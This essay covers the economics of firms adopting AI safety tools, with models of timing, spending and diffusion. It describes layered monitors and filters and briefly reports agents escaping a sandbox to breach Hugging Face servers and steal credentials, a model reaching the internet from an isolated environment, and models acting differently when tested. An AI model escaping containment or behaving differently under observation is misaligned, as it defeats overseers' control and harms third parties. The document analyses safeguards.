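# How Firms With Different Costs and Benefits Come to Adopt AI Safety Tools

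## Safety tools, the firms that use them and the stages of adoption

An AI safety tool finds, watches for or blocks harmful behaviour by an AI system or misuse of it. Firms that train AI models and firms that build products on other people's models both use these tools, but unevenly. One firm may run a tool on nearly everything its models do, another may buy it for a single product, and a third may know about it but not use it. Economists have studied uneven adoption of other technologies for decades, and they often start by assuming that firms differ in what a new technology costs them and how much they gain from it. Safety tools complicate this because much of the gain can go to people outside the firm that pays for them.

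### Evaluation, monitoring and filtering

Evaluation means testing a model or product for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour, before or after release. Testers give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains, while others look for problem behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. For example, a developer might check, some weeks before launch, whether a new chatbot could help a beginner break into a company's network. In August 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, tested an unreleased model named Astra for hacking ability. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out "critical" capabilities. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks, that level describes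 a model that can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

A test result is only a proxy for behaviour in use, because a model may recognise the test and act differently in it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports the surprising finding that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, though one might expect them to behave best when tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained somewhat useful for comparing models.

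Monitoring means checking an AI system's activity while it is in use, to detect misuse or malfunction. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Suppose a software firm asks its coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent starts copying the customer database to an outside server. A monitor detects that this isn't part of the task, and blocks the copying or alerts an engineer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes it as common practice to use a language model as the monitor, which reviews an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

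OpenAI monitors its own agents in layers, each of which costs more per case than the one before. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) describes how light classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. They pass on whatever they flag, and also a random 5% of the rest because OpenAI is still finding out whether they catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. A language model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. Next, an investigating agent reconstructs the case from the full history. In sensitive work, an automated check against network logs runs before anyone is called. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier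 AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

Filtering means automatically blocking harmful inputs or outputs, usually with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. If someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the classifier scores the exchange as harmful and the user gets a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage filter built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which alone can trigger a refusal. Filters and monitors overlap, but a filter classifies text, whereas a monitor tracks a course of action, which may be harmful even if no single message looks alarming.

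Firms also protect AI systems by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by running agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments with no internet access. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research for governments and the public, describes the combination of such measures as defence-in-depth, in which another layer may hold when one fails. The term "safety tool" does not cover training or sandboxing, but they affect what a tool is worth, since a monitor adds less if nothing gets out of the sandbox.

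### Developers and deployers

A developer is a firm that trains AI models. A deployer uses someone else's model in its own products or work. The table divides both groups further by size and regulation and gives the typical case for each kind of firm, though many firms will not fit it.

| Kind of firm | Revenue | Exposure to harm | Staff for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Large, much of it from AI or from products that contain it | Very wide: one flaw can reach every customer, and misuse can hurt people who are not customers | Specialist safety and security teams |
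| Small or open-weight developer | Often small; an open-weight model may earn little directly | Potentially wide, but hard for the developer to see once others run the model | Often a few researchers who also build the model |
| Large regulated deployer, such as a bank | Large, and mostly unrelated to AI | Concentrated on customers' money and personal data, under the eye of a supervisor | Many compliance and risk staff, fewer who know how models work |
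| Small deployer | Small | Slight for each firm, larger for all of them together | Usually nobody full-time |

The safety tools a firm can use also depend on where its model runs. Large developers mostly sell access to models on computers they control, so they can test a model before release and then filter and monitor its use. An open-weight developer publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download. Other people can then use and modify the model without the developer's oversight, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and a filter on the developer's servers has no effect on copies running elsewhere. Evaluation before publication is the main tool left, and the developer cannot recall the model if the test missed something. Some open-weight developers are large companies.

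Small developers can save resources by using a simple test to decide when to run a more demanding one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the published risk policies of both large developers, such as Google DeepMind, and small ones, such as Magic, a start-up that builds coding models. Magic's policy sets numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks. The company commits to running dedicated tests for dangerous abilities, and to further safeguards or a halt, once a model crosses them. A firm with few researchers can therefore get some warning without running the full set of tests on every model.

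Banks have the money and staff to use safety tools, but they have less access to the model than its developer does. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists financial services and critical national infrastructure among the high-stakes settings for AI agents. A bank that rents a model can test the finished product and filter its inputs and outputs, but it usually cannot inspect the model's internal activity, which stays on the developer's machines. A dental practice with a booking chatbot has even less control. It gets whatever filter its supplier has built in and probably never thinks about safety tools.

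### What a tool costs

The first cost of a safety tool is setting it up. Engineers have to connect the tool to the firm's systems, and sometimes rebuild those systems to fit it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened the environments in which it trains and tests its models, which took substantial engineering work and caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security. The work included network restrictions and stronger isolation as well as monitoring, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the cost came from monitoring. Much of the set-up cost is fixed, so a firm with a thousand users may pay nearly as much as a firm with a million.

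Computing costs, by contrast, grow with use. OpenAI estimates that its monitor adds about 20% to the computing used for the inference it monitors (inference is running a model, as opposed to training it). At this rate, monitoring a tenth of a firm's inference would add about 2% to its total inference bill, and monitoring all of it would add about 20%.

The extra computing these tools need can also fall fast. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's filter added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model it protected. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues built a more robust filter that needed 50% more computing than the earlier kind, then cut that filter's computing by a factor of more than 40. If those ratios apply to the 2025 filter, the overhead falls to roughly 1%. This estimate is loose because the filters protected different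 models, and every figure comes from Anthropic, which built the filters.

A filter also refuses some people who meant no harm. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points across 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's chatbot, or about 19 conversations. The newer system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. For a hypothetical chatbot with a million conversations a day, those rates would mean 3,800 refusals a day with the earlier system and 500 with the newer one. Some of those users presumably did want something dangerous, so the number of wrong refusals would be lower for both systems, but we can't tell from these rates how much lower.

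Delays are harder to value in money. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with Astra before its release, NPR reports. According to a standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The short test took little of OpenAI's time but gave SecureBio less evidence to work with. Longer delays tend to follow from what a tool finds. In September 2026 OpenAI's monitors caught a model in training that had reached the internet from an environment without internet access, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese outlet IT Home (IT之家). In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its newer safety requirements slow releases and that it held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its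 standards. A manager may attribute such delays to the tool, even though the tool revealed a fault that was already there.

Disclosure works in a similar way. A firm that tests its model may find something that it has to publish or that leaks. In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI told customers, rivals and regulators that a coming product might be dangerous. A firm that runs no tests never has to make such an announcement. This drawback grows with the quality of the tool, since a better test is more likely to find something embarrassing.

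### Private and social benefit

A good safety tool benefits a firm by preventing losses, such as a deleted database or a fraud that the firm's AI agent let through. The firm may also win customers who want assurance before they buy. Bengio and colleagues observe that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hold back the adoption of AI. Where a law or contract requires the tool, the firm avoids penalties by using it. The tool may also prevent harm to people who have no dealings with the firm.

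A tool's private benefit is the gain to the firm that adopts it, and its social benefit is the total gain to everyone, including that firm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox during an internal hacking test, ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained credentials there. OpenAI later replayed the episode with its newer monitors switched on. They raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI cautions that this is the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. If it is right, working monitors would have spared OpenAI some expensive repairs, which is a private benefit. They would also have spared Hugging Face a break-in, but OpenAI would gain financially from that part of the social benefit only if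 it would otherwise have had to compensate someone for the damage.

A firm's private benefit from a safety tool can include gains that come at someone else's expense. A firm that avoids a fine keeps money the state would have collected, and a firm that wins a customer from a competitor gains largely what the competitor loses. A tool that impresses auditors but stops very little harm can therefore benefit the firm more than it benefits society. Some costs also fall on outsiders. Bengio and colleagues note that developers who cut off suspicious users can inadvertently hinder useful safety research.

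A familiar worry is that a firm that considers only its own costs and benefits will pass over a tool that mostly benefits others, even if the tool is well worth its cost to society. Bengio and colleagues report the argument that developers' incentives fit poorly with thorough risk management, but they do not measure the gap. Only a firm's private benefit counts towards meeting its adoption threshold, which is the lowest yearly benefit at which adopting now is better than waiting or never adopting.

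### From awareness to full use

Firms adopt a safety tool in stages. A firm first learns that the tool exists and roughly what it does. It may then run a trial, either on a small scale or without letting the tool act. Cunningham and colleagues tried their filter in shadow deployment, where a classifier scores real traffic but blocks no requests. Partial use begins when the tool goes live for some products or teams, and full use means that it covers all the AI activity for which the firm could use it.

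Firms can abandon a safety tool at any point after a trial, but they seldom announce it. In the nearest public case, OpenAI narrowed its formal testing without ending it. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company took persuasion, the risk that its models might manipulate people's opinions, out of the framework that ties tests to safeguards. It said it would address this risk by other means, including limiting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse.

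Firms do not always go through the stages in order. A new legal duty can push a firm from awareness to wide use within months. The dental practice has a filter but went through none of the stages. Because the practice made no decision, it makes more sense to count the filter as its supplier's adoption.

Two measures describe how far a tool has spread. Breadth is the share of firms that have adopted it at all, and depth is the share of an adopting firm's AI use that the tool covers. Suppose ten banks each handle 10 million AI requests a month. Eight of them filter only their customer chatbot, which accounts for 1.5 million requests at each bank, and the other two have no filter. The remaining 8.5 million requests at each of the eight banks come from staff assistants, coding agents and document processing, and are unfiltered. Breadth is 80%, depth is 15%, and the filters cover 12% of all requests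 at the ten banks. Surveys that ask only whether a firm uses a safety tool measure breadth, so they can overstate how much AI use the tool covers.

Even depth can mislead, because it counts every request equally and the uncovered requests may be the dangerous ones. OpenAI had safeguards on its public products before July 2026, and said in a later post that, judging by retrospective testing, they would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. But the incident began in internal hacking tests, where the company had not switched on its monitors for misbehaviour. A count of adopters that June would still have included OpenAI. By November, its coverage was deeper but still partial. OpenAI described its monitoring as covering most internal and external deployment settings, including every internal deployment with tools.

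Firms decide separately whether to adopt AI and whether to adopt a safety tool for it, and their use of AI can grow faster than their use of the tool. Suppose one of the invented banks triples its AI use to 30 million requests a month, with all the growth in coding agents and staff assistants. Its filter still covers the same 1.5 million chatbot requests. The bank still counts as an adopter of filtering, but its depth of adoption, the share of requests filtered, has fallen from 15% to 5%.

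## When a safety tool pays for a single firm

At any moment, a firm considering a safety tool chooses between adopting it now and putting off the decision, as Hall (2004) points out in *Innovation and Diffusion*. It rarely has to rule the tool out for good. The benefits of a new technology arrive year by year, while much of the cost comes at the start and is sunk, meaning the firm cannot recover it. For a safety tool, the sunk cost is mostly the set-up work.

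### The timing rule

Suppose that a tool brings a firm a gain of b dollars a year, after running costs, from the day the firm adopts it and for ever after. Adopting at date T costs a one-off sum C(T), which falls over time as suppliers make the tool easier to install. The firm discounts future money at a yearly rate r. An endless stream of b dollars a year is then worth b/r at the moment it starts, so adopting at date T has a value today of

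V(T) = e^(−rT) × [b/r − C(T)]

The bracket is the firm's net gain on the day it adopts, and the factor in front converts that gain into today's money. Differentiating with respect to T shows what a short delay does to the value:

V′(T) = e^(−rT) × [rC(T) − C′(T) − b]

As long as this bracket is positive, the firm gains by waiting. It should adopt as soon as b is at least its adoption threshold, rC(T) − C′(T). The rule works when the threshold falls steadily, so that a firm that has reached it never drops below it.

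While the firm waits, it loses b, the yearly gain it would have had from the tool. It earns rC, the return on the money it has not yet spent, and saves the amount by which the price drops. The rate of change of the cost, C′, is negative here, so subtracting it raises the threshold.

Later sections reuse this invented example. Setting up the tool costs $1m today, the cost falls at a continuous rate of 30% a year, and r is 10%. At first, the unspent $1m earns $100,000 a year and the cost falls at $300,000 a year, so the threshold is $400,000 a year. The threshold is proportional to the cost, so it also falls at 30% a year, and a firm with an annual benefit b below $400,000 adopts after ln(400,000/b)/0.3 years. The table compares the gains from adopting today and from adopting on the best date for four invented firms, in today's money.

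| Yearly benefit b | Best date to adopt | Set-up cost on that date | Net gain from adopting today | Net gain from adopting on the best date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | now | $1,000,000 | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| $200,000 | after 2.3 years | $500,000 | $1.0m | $1.19m |
| $100,000 | after 4.6 years | $250,000 | $0 | $0.47m |
| $50,000 | after 6.9 years | $125,000 | −$0.5m | $0.19m |

A firm may do better to wait even when a tool would already pay for itself. If the firm with a benefit of $200,000 adopts today, it spends $1m on a stream of benefits worth $2m. If it waits 2.3 years, its set-up cost halves, and this saving is worth more than the benefits it misses in the meantime. A manager who asks only whether benefits exceed costs would therefore buy too early.

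Stokey (2021), in *Technology diffusion*, derives the same condition for a firm that decides once per period. The firm adopts now only if one period's gain exceeds the suitably discounted fall in cost from waiting one more period. In her model the cost falls because firms learn from earlier adopters, whereas in the invented example it falls by itself.

A faster fall in cost can delay adoption or bring it forward. If the cost fell at 60% a year instead of 30%, the threshold would start at $700,000, and the firm with a benefit of $400,000 would wait about 11 months instead of adopting now. The firm with a benefit of $50,000 would adopt after 4.4 years instead of 6.9, because the cost would fall low enough for it sooner. Stokey finds that a faster fall in equipment prices always delays adoption, but in a model where the equipment becomes worthwhile mainly because wages rise.

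### What a filter costs to run

The gain b is what remains after running costs, and for filters the most detailed public figures on these costs come from Anthropic. Its 2025 filter needed 23.7% extra computing, a large improvement on an earlier prototype. According to Anthropic's announcement, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used so much computing that it might not have been practical to deploy. Sharma and colleagues reduced the computing partly by training the classifiers from a smaller Claude model. They calculated the 23.7% assuming an efficient set-up, for instance one that stores text the classifier has already processed to avoid processing it again. A firm with a less efficient set-up would pay more.

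The 2025 filter's rise in refusals, 0.38 percentage points, was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be zero or noticeably higher.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the cheaper successor adds about 1% to computing on the traffic of one model, Claude Opus 4.0. The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month on another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Much of the saving comes from the first stage, a very small classifier called a probe, which reads internal activity that the protected model already produces. The 1% may not carry over to other models, because a classifier of a given size adds a larger percentage to the computing bill of a small model than to that of a large one.

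A hypothetical firm spends $2m a year running its models and would avoid $220,000 of losses a year with a filter. At the 2025 overhead, computing for the filter would cost $474,000 a year, so the firm would be worse off even if installation were free. At a 1% overhead, computing would cost $20,000 a year and b would be $200,000, which puts the firm in the second row of the table.

An expected fall in running costs does not give a firm the same reason to wait as an expected fall in installation costs. A firm that adopts early pays the higher running cost only until the better version arrives, if it can switch easily, but a firm that paid $1m for set-up gets nothing back when the price drops to $500,000. If b changes over time, the firm should compare the current year's gain with the threshold. It has no reason to delay a filter that already clears the threshold just because next year's filter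 will use less computing.

High running costs also give a firm more reason to abandon a tool. Hall observes that firms seldom give up an adopted technology, because they would lose its benefits without recovering the sunk cost. This holds when yearly running costs are small. If a filter costs a firm more in computing and lost customers than it saves by preventing losses, the firm should switch it off, however much it spent on installation.

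### How much to spend

The timing rule treats a tool as a single purchase, but a firm often chooses an amount, such as how much of its agents' activity to monitor or how many people should review alerts. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. Their model has become a standard starting point in the economics of computer security.

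The firm in the model faces an attack with probability t and loses λ dollars if the attack succeeds. Without further protection an attack succeeds with probability v, which Gordon and Loeb call the vulnerability. Writing L for tλ, the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends z dollars on security, the probability of success drops to S(z, v), and the firm's expected net benefit is

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

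The firm should keep spending until one more dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that an invulnerable asset stays invulnerable and that vulnerability stays at v if the firm spends nothing. They also assume that each further dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, though enough money can bring the risk as close to zero as the firm likes. They examine two families of curves that fit these assumptions, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where z is the amount spent and α > 0 and β ≥ 1 measure how productive the spending is. For both families, the best level of spending is less than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing.

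The best level of spending is often much lower. In the first family, with β = 1, α = 0.00001, L = $400,000 and v = 0.5, the expected loss is $200,000, and the firm does best to spend about $41,000, or 21% of that loss. This lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 50% to about 35% and leaves the firm about $17,000 better off than spending nothing would. When β = 1, the best spending never exceeds 25% of the expected loss, whatever the other values are.

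Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved the 37% limit for a much wider class of curves, as did Baryshnikov independently, according to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022). The condition is that S is log-convex in spending, which means that no dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The argument is short:

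1. Let R be the expected loss that remains when the firm has spent the best amount, z*. At that point one more dollar removes one dollar of loss, which is a proportion 1/R of what remains.
2. By log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion. The loss before any spending, vL, must therefore be at least R × e^(z*/R).
3. Writing u for z*/R and rearranging, z* is at most vL × u × e^(−u). The expression u × e^(−u) is never larger than 1/e, which it reaches at u = 1.

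So the limit depends on how well the firm's protections work together. Lelarge motivates log-convexity with a firm that picks from a list of independent protections, each of which multiplies the remaining risk by some factor. Such a firm buys the best value first, so later purchases remove smaller proportions of the remaining risk for the same money. This describes a second filter placed behind a first quite well, but it is a poor description of tools that depend on each other. A monitor with nobody to answer its alerts may stop very little, and hiring people to answer them may then remove a larger share of the risk than the monitor did.

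The 37% figure does not always hold, even under the original assumptions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed curves for which the best spending is arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. Without the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, the best spending can approach 100%. His curves describe a threat that a firm can almost eliminate with a finite budget. Some AI risks may be like this, since a deployer can remove an agent's access to the customer database. Against such risks, a firm has good reason to keep paying until the risk is nearly gone.

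Gordon and Loeb also assume that the firm already has some security in place, so new spending involves no fixed cost. Firms adopting their first safety tool usually do face a fixed cost. The firm in the calculation above gained only $17,000, so it would spend nothing if the set-up cost were higher than that. A firm may also spend nothing because it is too vulnerable. With the second family of curves and the same α and L, spending pays only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, a modest budget hardly lowers the risk, so the firm whose model is easiest to misuse might rationally leave it unprotected.

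Economists have started to apply this kind of model to AI. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models accidents such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and assumes that their cost falls as a firm adds safety training data. The formula for this decline is mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's, though Tsoy takes it from research on how models improve with more data. The match makes it more plausible that Gordon and Loeb's conclusions apply to everyday AI errors, but it isn't evidence about filters or monitors, whose costs and effects may follow a different curve.

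### Waiting for information

A firm may not know how much a safety tool would benefit it, because it may have little idea how often people will try to misuse its product. This uncertainty can justify waiting even if the price never falls. Suppose that set-up costs a steady $1m and r is still 10%. The tool is equally likely to be worth $250,000 or $20,000 a year, and the firm will learn which after a year. If it adopts today, the benefits are worth $1.35m on average, a gain of $350,000. If it waits, it adopts only if the tool is worth $250,000 a year, and the expected gain in today's money is about $680,000.

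The difference of about $330,000 is the option value of waiting, which comes from being able to decline the purchase after bad news. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) shows that the usual rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs ignores this value, which can be large for realistic numbers. In many cases a project has to be worth at least twice its cost before investing is best. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later developed this into a general theory of investment under uncertainty. The option has value because the cost is sunk. A firm that could return the tool for a refund would lose little by trying it at once.

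The argument also holds only if the firm learns something while it waits. A bank that leaves its chatbot unfiltered may never find out what a filter would have caught. A trial often provides better information than waiting. It also sinks only a small part of the cost, so uncertainty is a reason for a cheap trial at least as often as a reason for delay.

### When the harm is larger than the firm

A firm can lose no more than it owns, so if it causes more harm than that, the victims bear the rest. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it cannot pay the court's judgment in full. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person will treat the accident as if it would cost $30,000, and so take too little care. For the same reason, an electricity company with $100m in assets might build a nuclear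 plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

For example, suppose a safety tool lowers the yearly chance of a serious misuse of a firm's model from 1% to 0.2%, and such a misuse would cause $1bn of harm. Society gains $8m a year from the tool. Suppose also that the firm is strictly liable, meaning that it must pay for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Each year the firm itself gains only 0.8% of what it has to lose. With the set-up cost from the timing example, a firm with $50m to lose gains $400,000 a year and adopts at once. A firm with $5m to lose gains $40,000 a year and waits 7.7 years, which adds about $61m of expected harm. Both firms pose the same risk, so society gains just as much when the smaller one adopts.

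Shavell proves that, in general, a party with very low assets takes no care under strict liability, and that above some level of assets, care rises with assets. Incentives are stronger under negligence, where a party is liable only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts treated the tool as sufficient care, the firm with $5m would escape liability entirely by adopting it. It would then gain 1% of its assets, or $50,000 a year, instead of the $40,000 it would gain under strict liability. With a weaker tool that removed only a tenth of the risk, the firm would gain $5,000 a year under strict liability but still $50,000 under negligence.

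Insurance does not close the gap by itself. In Shavell's example, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for harm that the insured party would never have had to pay for, so a party with low assets may reasonably choose not to buy insurance. Firms that do buy cover take proper care only if the insurer can see what they do and set the premium accordingly. An insurer could easily check that a filter is installed but would struggle to check whether anyone reads the alerts. Governments can require firms to hold a minimum of assets or insurance, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that this may keep some parties with low assets from activities they ought to engage in.

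### A filter against catastrophic misuse

Filters like Anthropic's exist mainly to prevent rare and extreme harm, such as someone using a model to help make a biological weapon. They raise all the difficulties above at once, as in another invented case. A developer has $1bn to lose and spends $50m a year on running its models. Each year there is a 0.1% chance that someone uses a model to cause $100bn of harm, and a filter would prevent nine in ten such events. The filter costs $1m to set up, and that cost falls by 30% a year, as before.

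Society gains $90m a year from the filter, but the developer gains at most $900,000, because the most it can lose is $1bn. With the 2025 overhead of 23.7%, the computing would cost the developer $11.85m a year, so it would never adopt voluntarily, even though adoption would leave society $78m a year better off. With the successor's overhead of 1%, the computing costs $500,000, the developer's b is $400,000, and it adopts at once. It adopts because researchers made the filter cheaper to run, not because its estimate of the danger changed.

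At that price, the developer spends half of its own expected loss of $1m a year. This exceeds Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit, but the spending is still worthwhile. The limit assumes that a firm can buy protection a little at a time. Here the choice is closer to all or nothing, because if the developer filtered only half of its products, a determined misuser would switch to the other half.

Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses because their model assumes a risk-neutral firm, one that cares only about the average outcome, and they consider this assumption unrealistic when a loss is immense. A risk-averse firm would spend more. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks. So the models that specify most precisely how much a firm should spend do not apply to the harms that matter most to society, and the judgment-proof problem suggests that firms left to themselves would spend far too little on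 preventing those harms.

The developer's decision also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the gain falls to $450,000, less than the cost of the computing, and the developer never adopts. Waiting reveals little about the probability. Suppose the developer thinks yearly chances of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely. After ten years without a catastrophe, it should still give the higher chance a probability of 49.8%, because ten quiet years are almost certain either way. Tests of what the model can do are much more informative, and a developer can run them in weeks. Evaluating this kind of risk is valuable in itself, because the developer can use the results to decide whether a filter is worth buying.

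Customers and laws can supply some of the missing incentive. Large customers may refuse to buy from a developer without safeguards, and a law can penalize a developer for having no filter. A penalty can work where liability fails, because the developer can afford to pay it. In the case above, a yearly fine of $50,000 for having no filter would bring b back to zero at the lower probability, and a fine of $450,000 would bring it back to today's $400,000, at which the developer adopts.

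## How differences between firms produce an adoption curve

Every firm that follows the timing rule has its own date for adopting a safety tool, and the share of firms using the tool rises as those dates pass. For many technologies this share follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. Hall gives the example of electric motors, which provided about 4% of the power in American factories in 1898 and levelled off at around 90% about forty years later.

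The shape of an adoption curve alone does not reveal its cause, because two different processes can produce the same shape. Firms may all know about a technology that becomes worthwhile for them at different dates, or they may hear at different dates about a technology that was worthwhile for all of them from the start. Geroski, in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, describes missing information as the most common explanation and differences between firms as its main rival.

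### Firms with different thresholds

The economist Paul David developed the model based on differences between firms in a paper dated 1969, which was published decades later as *A contribution to the theory of diffusion* (David, 2025). His best-known application of the model is to the mechanical reaper, a machine for harvesting grain. As Hall recounts, a reaper cost the same however much grain its owner had, so it paid only on farms above a certain size. The reaper spread more slowly in Britain than in the United States partly because British farmers worked small fields divided by hedgerows.

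In the general version of the model, each firm has a yearly benefit b from the technology, and it adopts once b reaches the adoption threshold θ(t), which falls over time. If benefits are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with median m and log standard deviation σ, the share of firms that have adopted by year t is

F(t) = Φ([ln m − ln θ(t)] / σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function. Economists call this a probit model, after the statistical method that uses the same function.

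The invented safety tool from the timing example has a threshold that starts at $400,000 a year and falls by 30% a year. Suppose that a large group of invented firms has a median benefit of $100,000 and a log standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of them gain between $37,000 and $272,000 a year. The formula becomes

F(t) = Φ(0.3t − 1.386)

where 1.386 is the logarithm of 4, the ratio between the starting threshold and the median benefit. About 8% of the firms adopt at once, 50% have adopted after 4.6 years and 92% after 9.2 years. Adoption is fastest in the middle, at about 12% of all firms a year, because the falling threshold is then passing through the most crowded part of the distribution.

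The more firms differ, the more their adoption is spread out over time. If the log standard deviation were 2, 24% of firms would adopt at once, but only 76% would have adopted after 9.2 years. If it were 0.5, almost no firm would adopt at the start, and almost every firm would have adopted after 9.2 years. In both cases, half the firms would have adopted after 4.6 years, so a forecaster who knows only the typical firm's benefit can predict that date correctly but still be far off on the rest of the curve.

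All the invented firms adopt eventually, because a lognormal benefit is always positive. Real firms will never adopt a tool that costs more to run than the losses it would prevent, and the curve then levels off below 100%.

Historians have tested this kind of model on real data. *The Mechanization of Reaping in Nineteenth-Century Ontario* (2010) adds the actual distribution of farm sizes to David's model and reproduces the S-shaped spread of the reaper between 1850 and 1870. Improvements in the machine's design explain most of the spread, followed by increases in the scale of farming and changes in the prices of labour and other inputs. According to David's *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, a 1979 study by the economist Stephen Davies found that new production methods in British industry spread more slowly where firms typically produced on a smaller scale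 and where the investment took longer to pay back. Both results are consistent with firms adopting a technology once it becomes worthwhile for them.

### News that passes from user to user

The rival explanation grew out of research on hybrid corn, a high-yielding kind of maize. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted S-shaped curves to its spread across the American Midwest and found that it spread faster where farmers could expect larger profits. David (2003) points out in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* that Griliches did not explain why farmers in a given region failed to switch all at once. Edwin Mansfield, who studied industrial innovations in the 1960s, attributed such delays to a lack of information, which firms got by word of mouth from firms that already used the innovation.

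The mathematics is the same as for an infection. Let P be the share of firms that have adopted. Each user meets other firms at random, so a fraction 1 − P of the firms it meets are non-users. If η measures how often users meet other firms and how often a meeting leads to adoption, then

dP/dt = ηP(1 − P)

The solution is the logistic curve, P(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−η(t − t₀))), where t₀ is the date at which half the firms have adopted. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to pass on the news, and slow at the end because most firms that users meet have already adopted.

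With no users at the start, nothing ever happens in this model. The marketing scholar Frank Bass dealt with this in 1969 by adding a source of information outside the group:

dP/dt = (p + qP)(1 − P)

Here p is the yearly rate at which non-users adopt because of advertising, the press or other outside sources, and q measures the influence of existing users. Hall reports estimates for consumer durables in which word of mouth matters much more than the media.

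Firms might learn from one another that a safety tool exists, that it works on products like their own, or that it refuses few legitimate customers. Each user's experience makes the next firm more confident. Adoption can spread this way even if the firms are identical and the price stays the same.

David objects that this account has no economic theory of information. In it, firms do not decide whether searching for information is worth the cost, and suppliers do not decide how much to spend on informing them. His own models assumed that every firm was fully informed. He did not consider that realistic, but the models showed that long delays can occur even when nobody lacks information.

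### Telling the two curves apart

An epidemic curve can look almost exactly like the invented threshold curve. Suppose 8% of a group of identical firms use the tool at the start and η is 0.52, so each user brings in about one new firm every two years while non-users are plentiful. The table compares the share of firms that have adopted under each model.

| Year | Threshold model | Epidemic model |
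|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% |
| 2 | 22% | 20% |
| 4 | 43% | 42% |
| 6 | 66% | 67% |
| 8 | 84% | 85% |
| 10 | 95% | 94% |

The curves differ by less than 1.5 percentage points throughout these ten years. A survey of 200 firms has a margin of error of up to 7 points, so it could not distinguish them. Take-off, Hall's more precise measure of shape, helps little. It is the point at which adoption accelerates most, and she notes that it comes when about 15% of firms have adopted on a normal curve and about 20% on a logistic one. In the invented example, these points are 1.3 and 2.1 years after the start, respectively, too close together for a yearly survey to separate.

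Data on individual firms would distinguish the threshold model from the epidemic model. In the threshold model, the firms that benefit most adopt first. Those adopting in the first year gain at least $296,000 a year from the tool, and those adopting in the eighth year gain between $36,000 and $49,000. In the epidemic model, contacts determine the order, so a typical firm adopting in the eighth year gains as much as one adopting in the first. A researcher with adoption dates and a reasonable proxy for benefit, such as the amount of AI use or past losses from misuse, could check which pattern holds. It would also help to ask non-users whether they know about the tool and what it costs.

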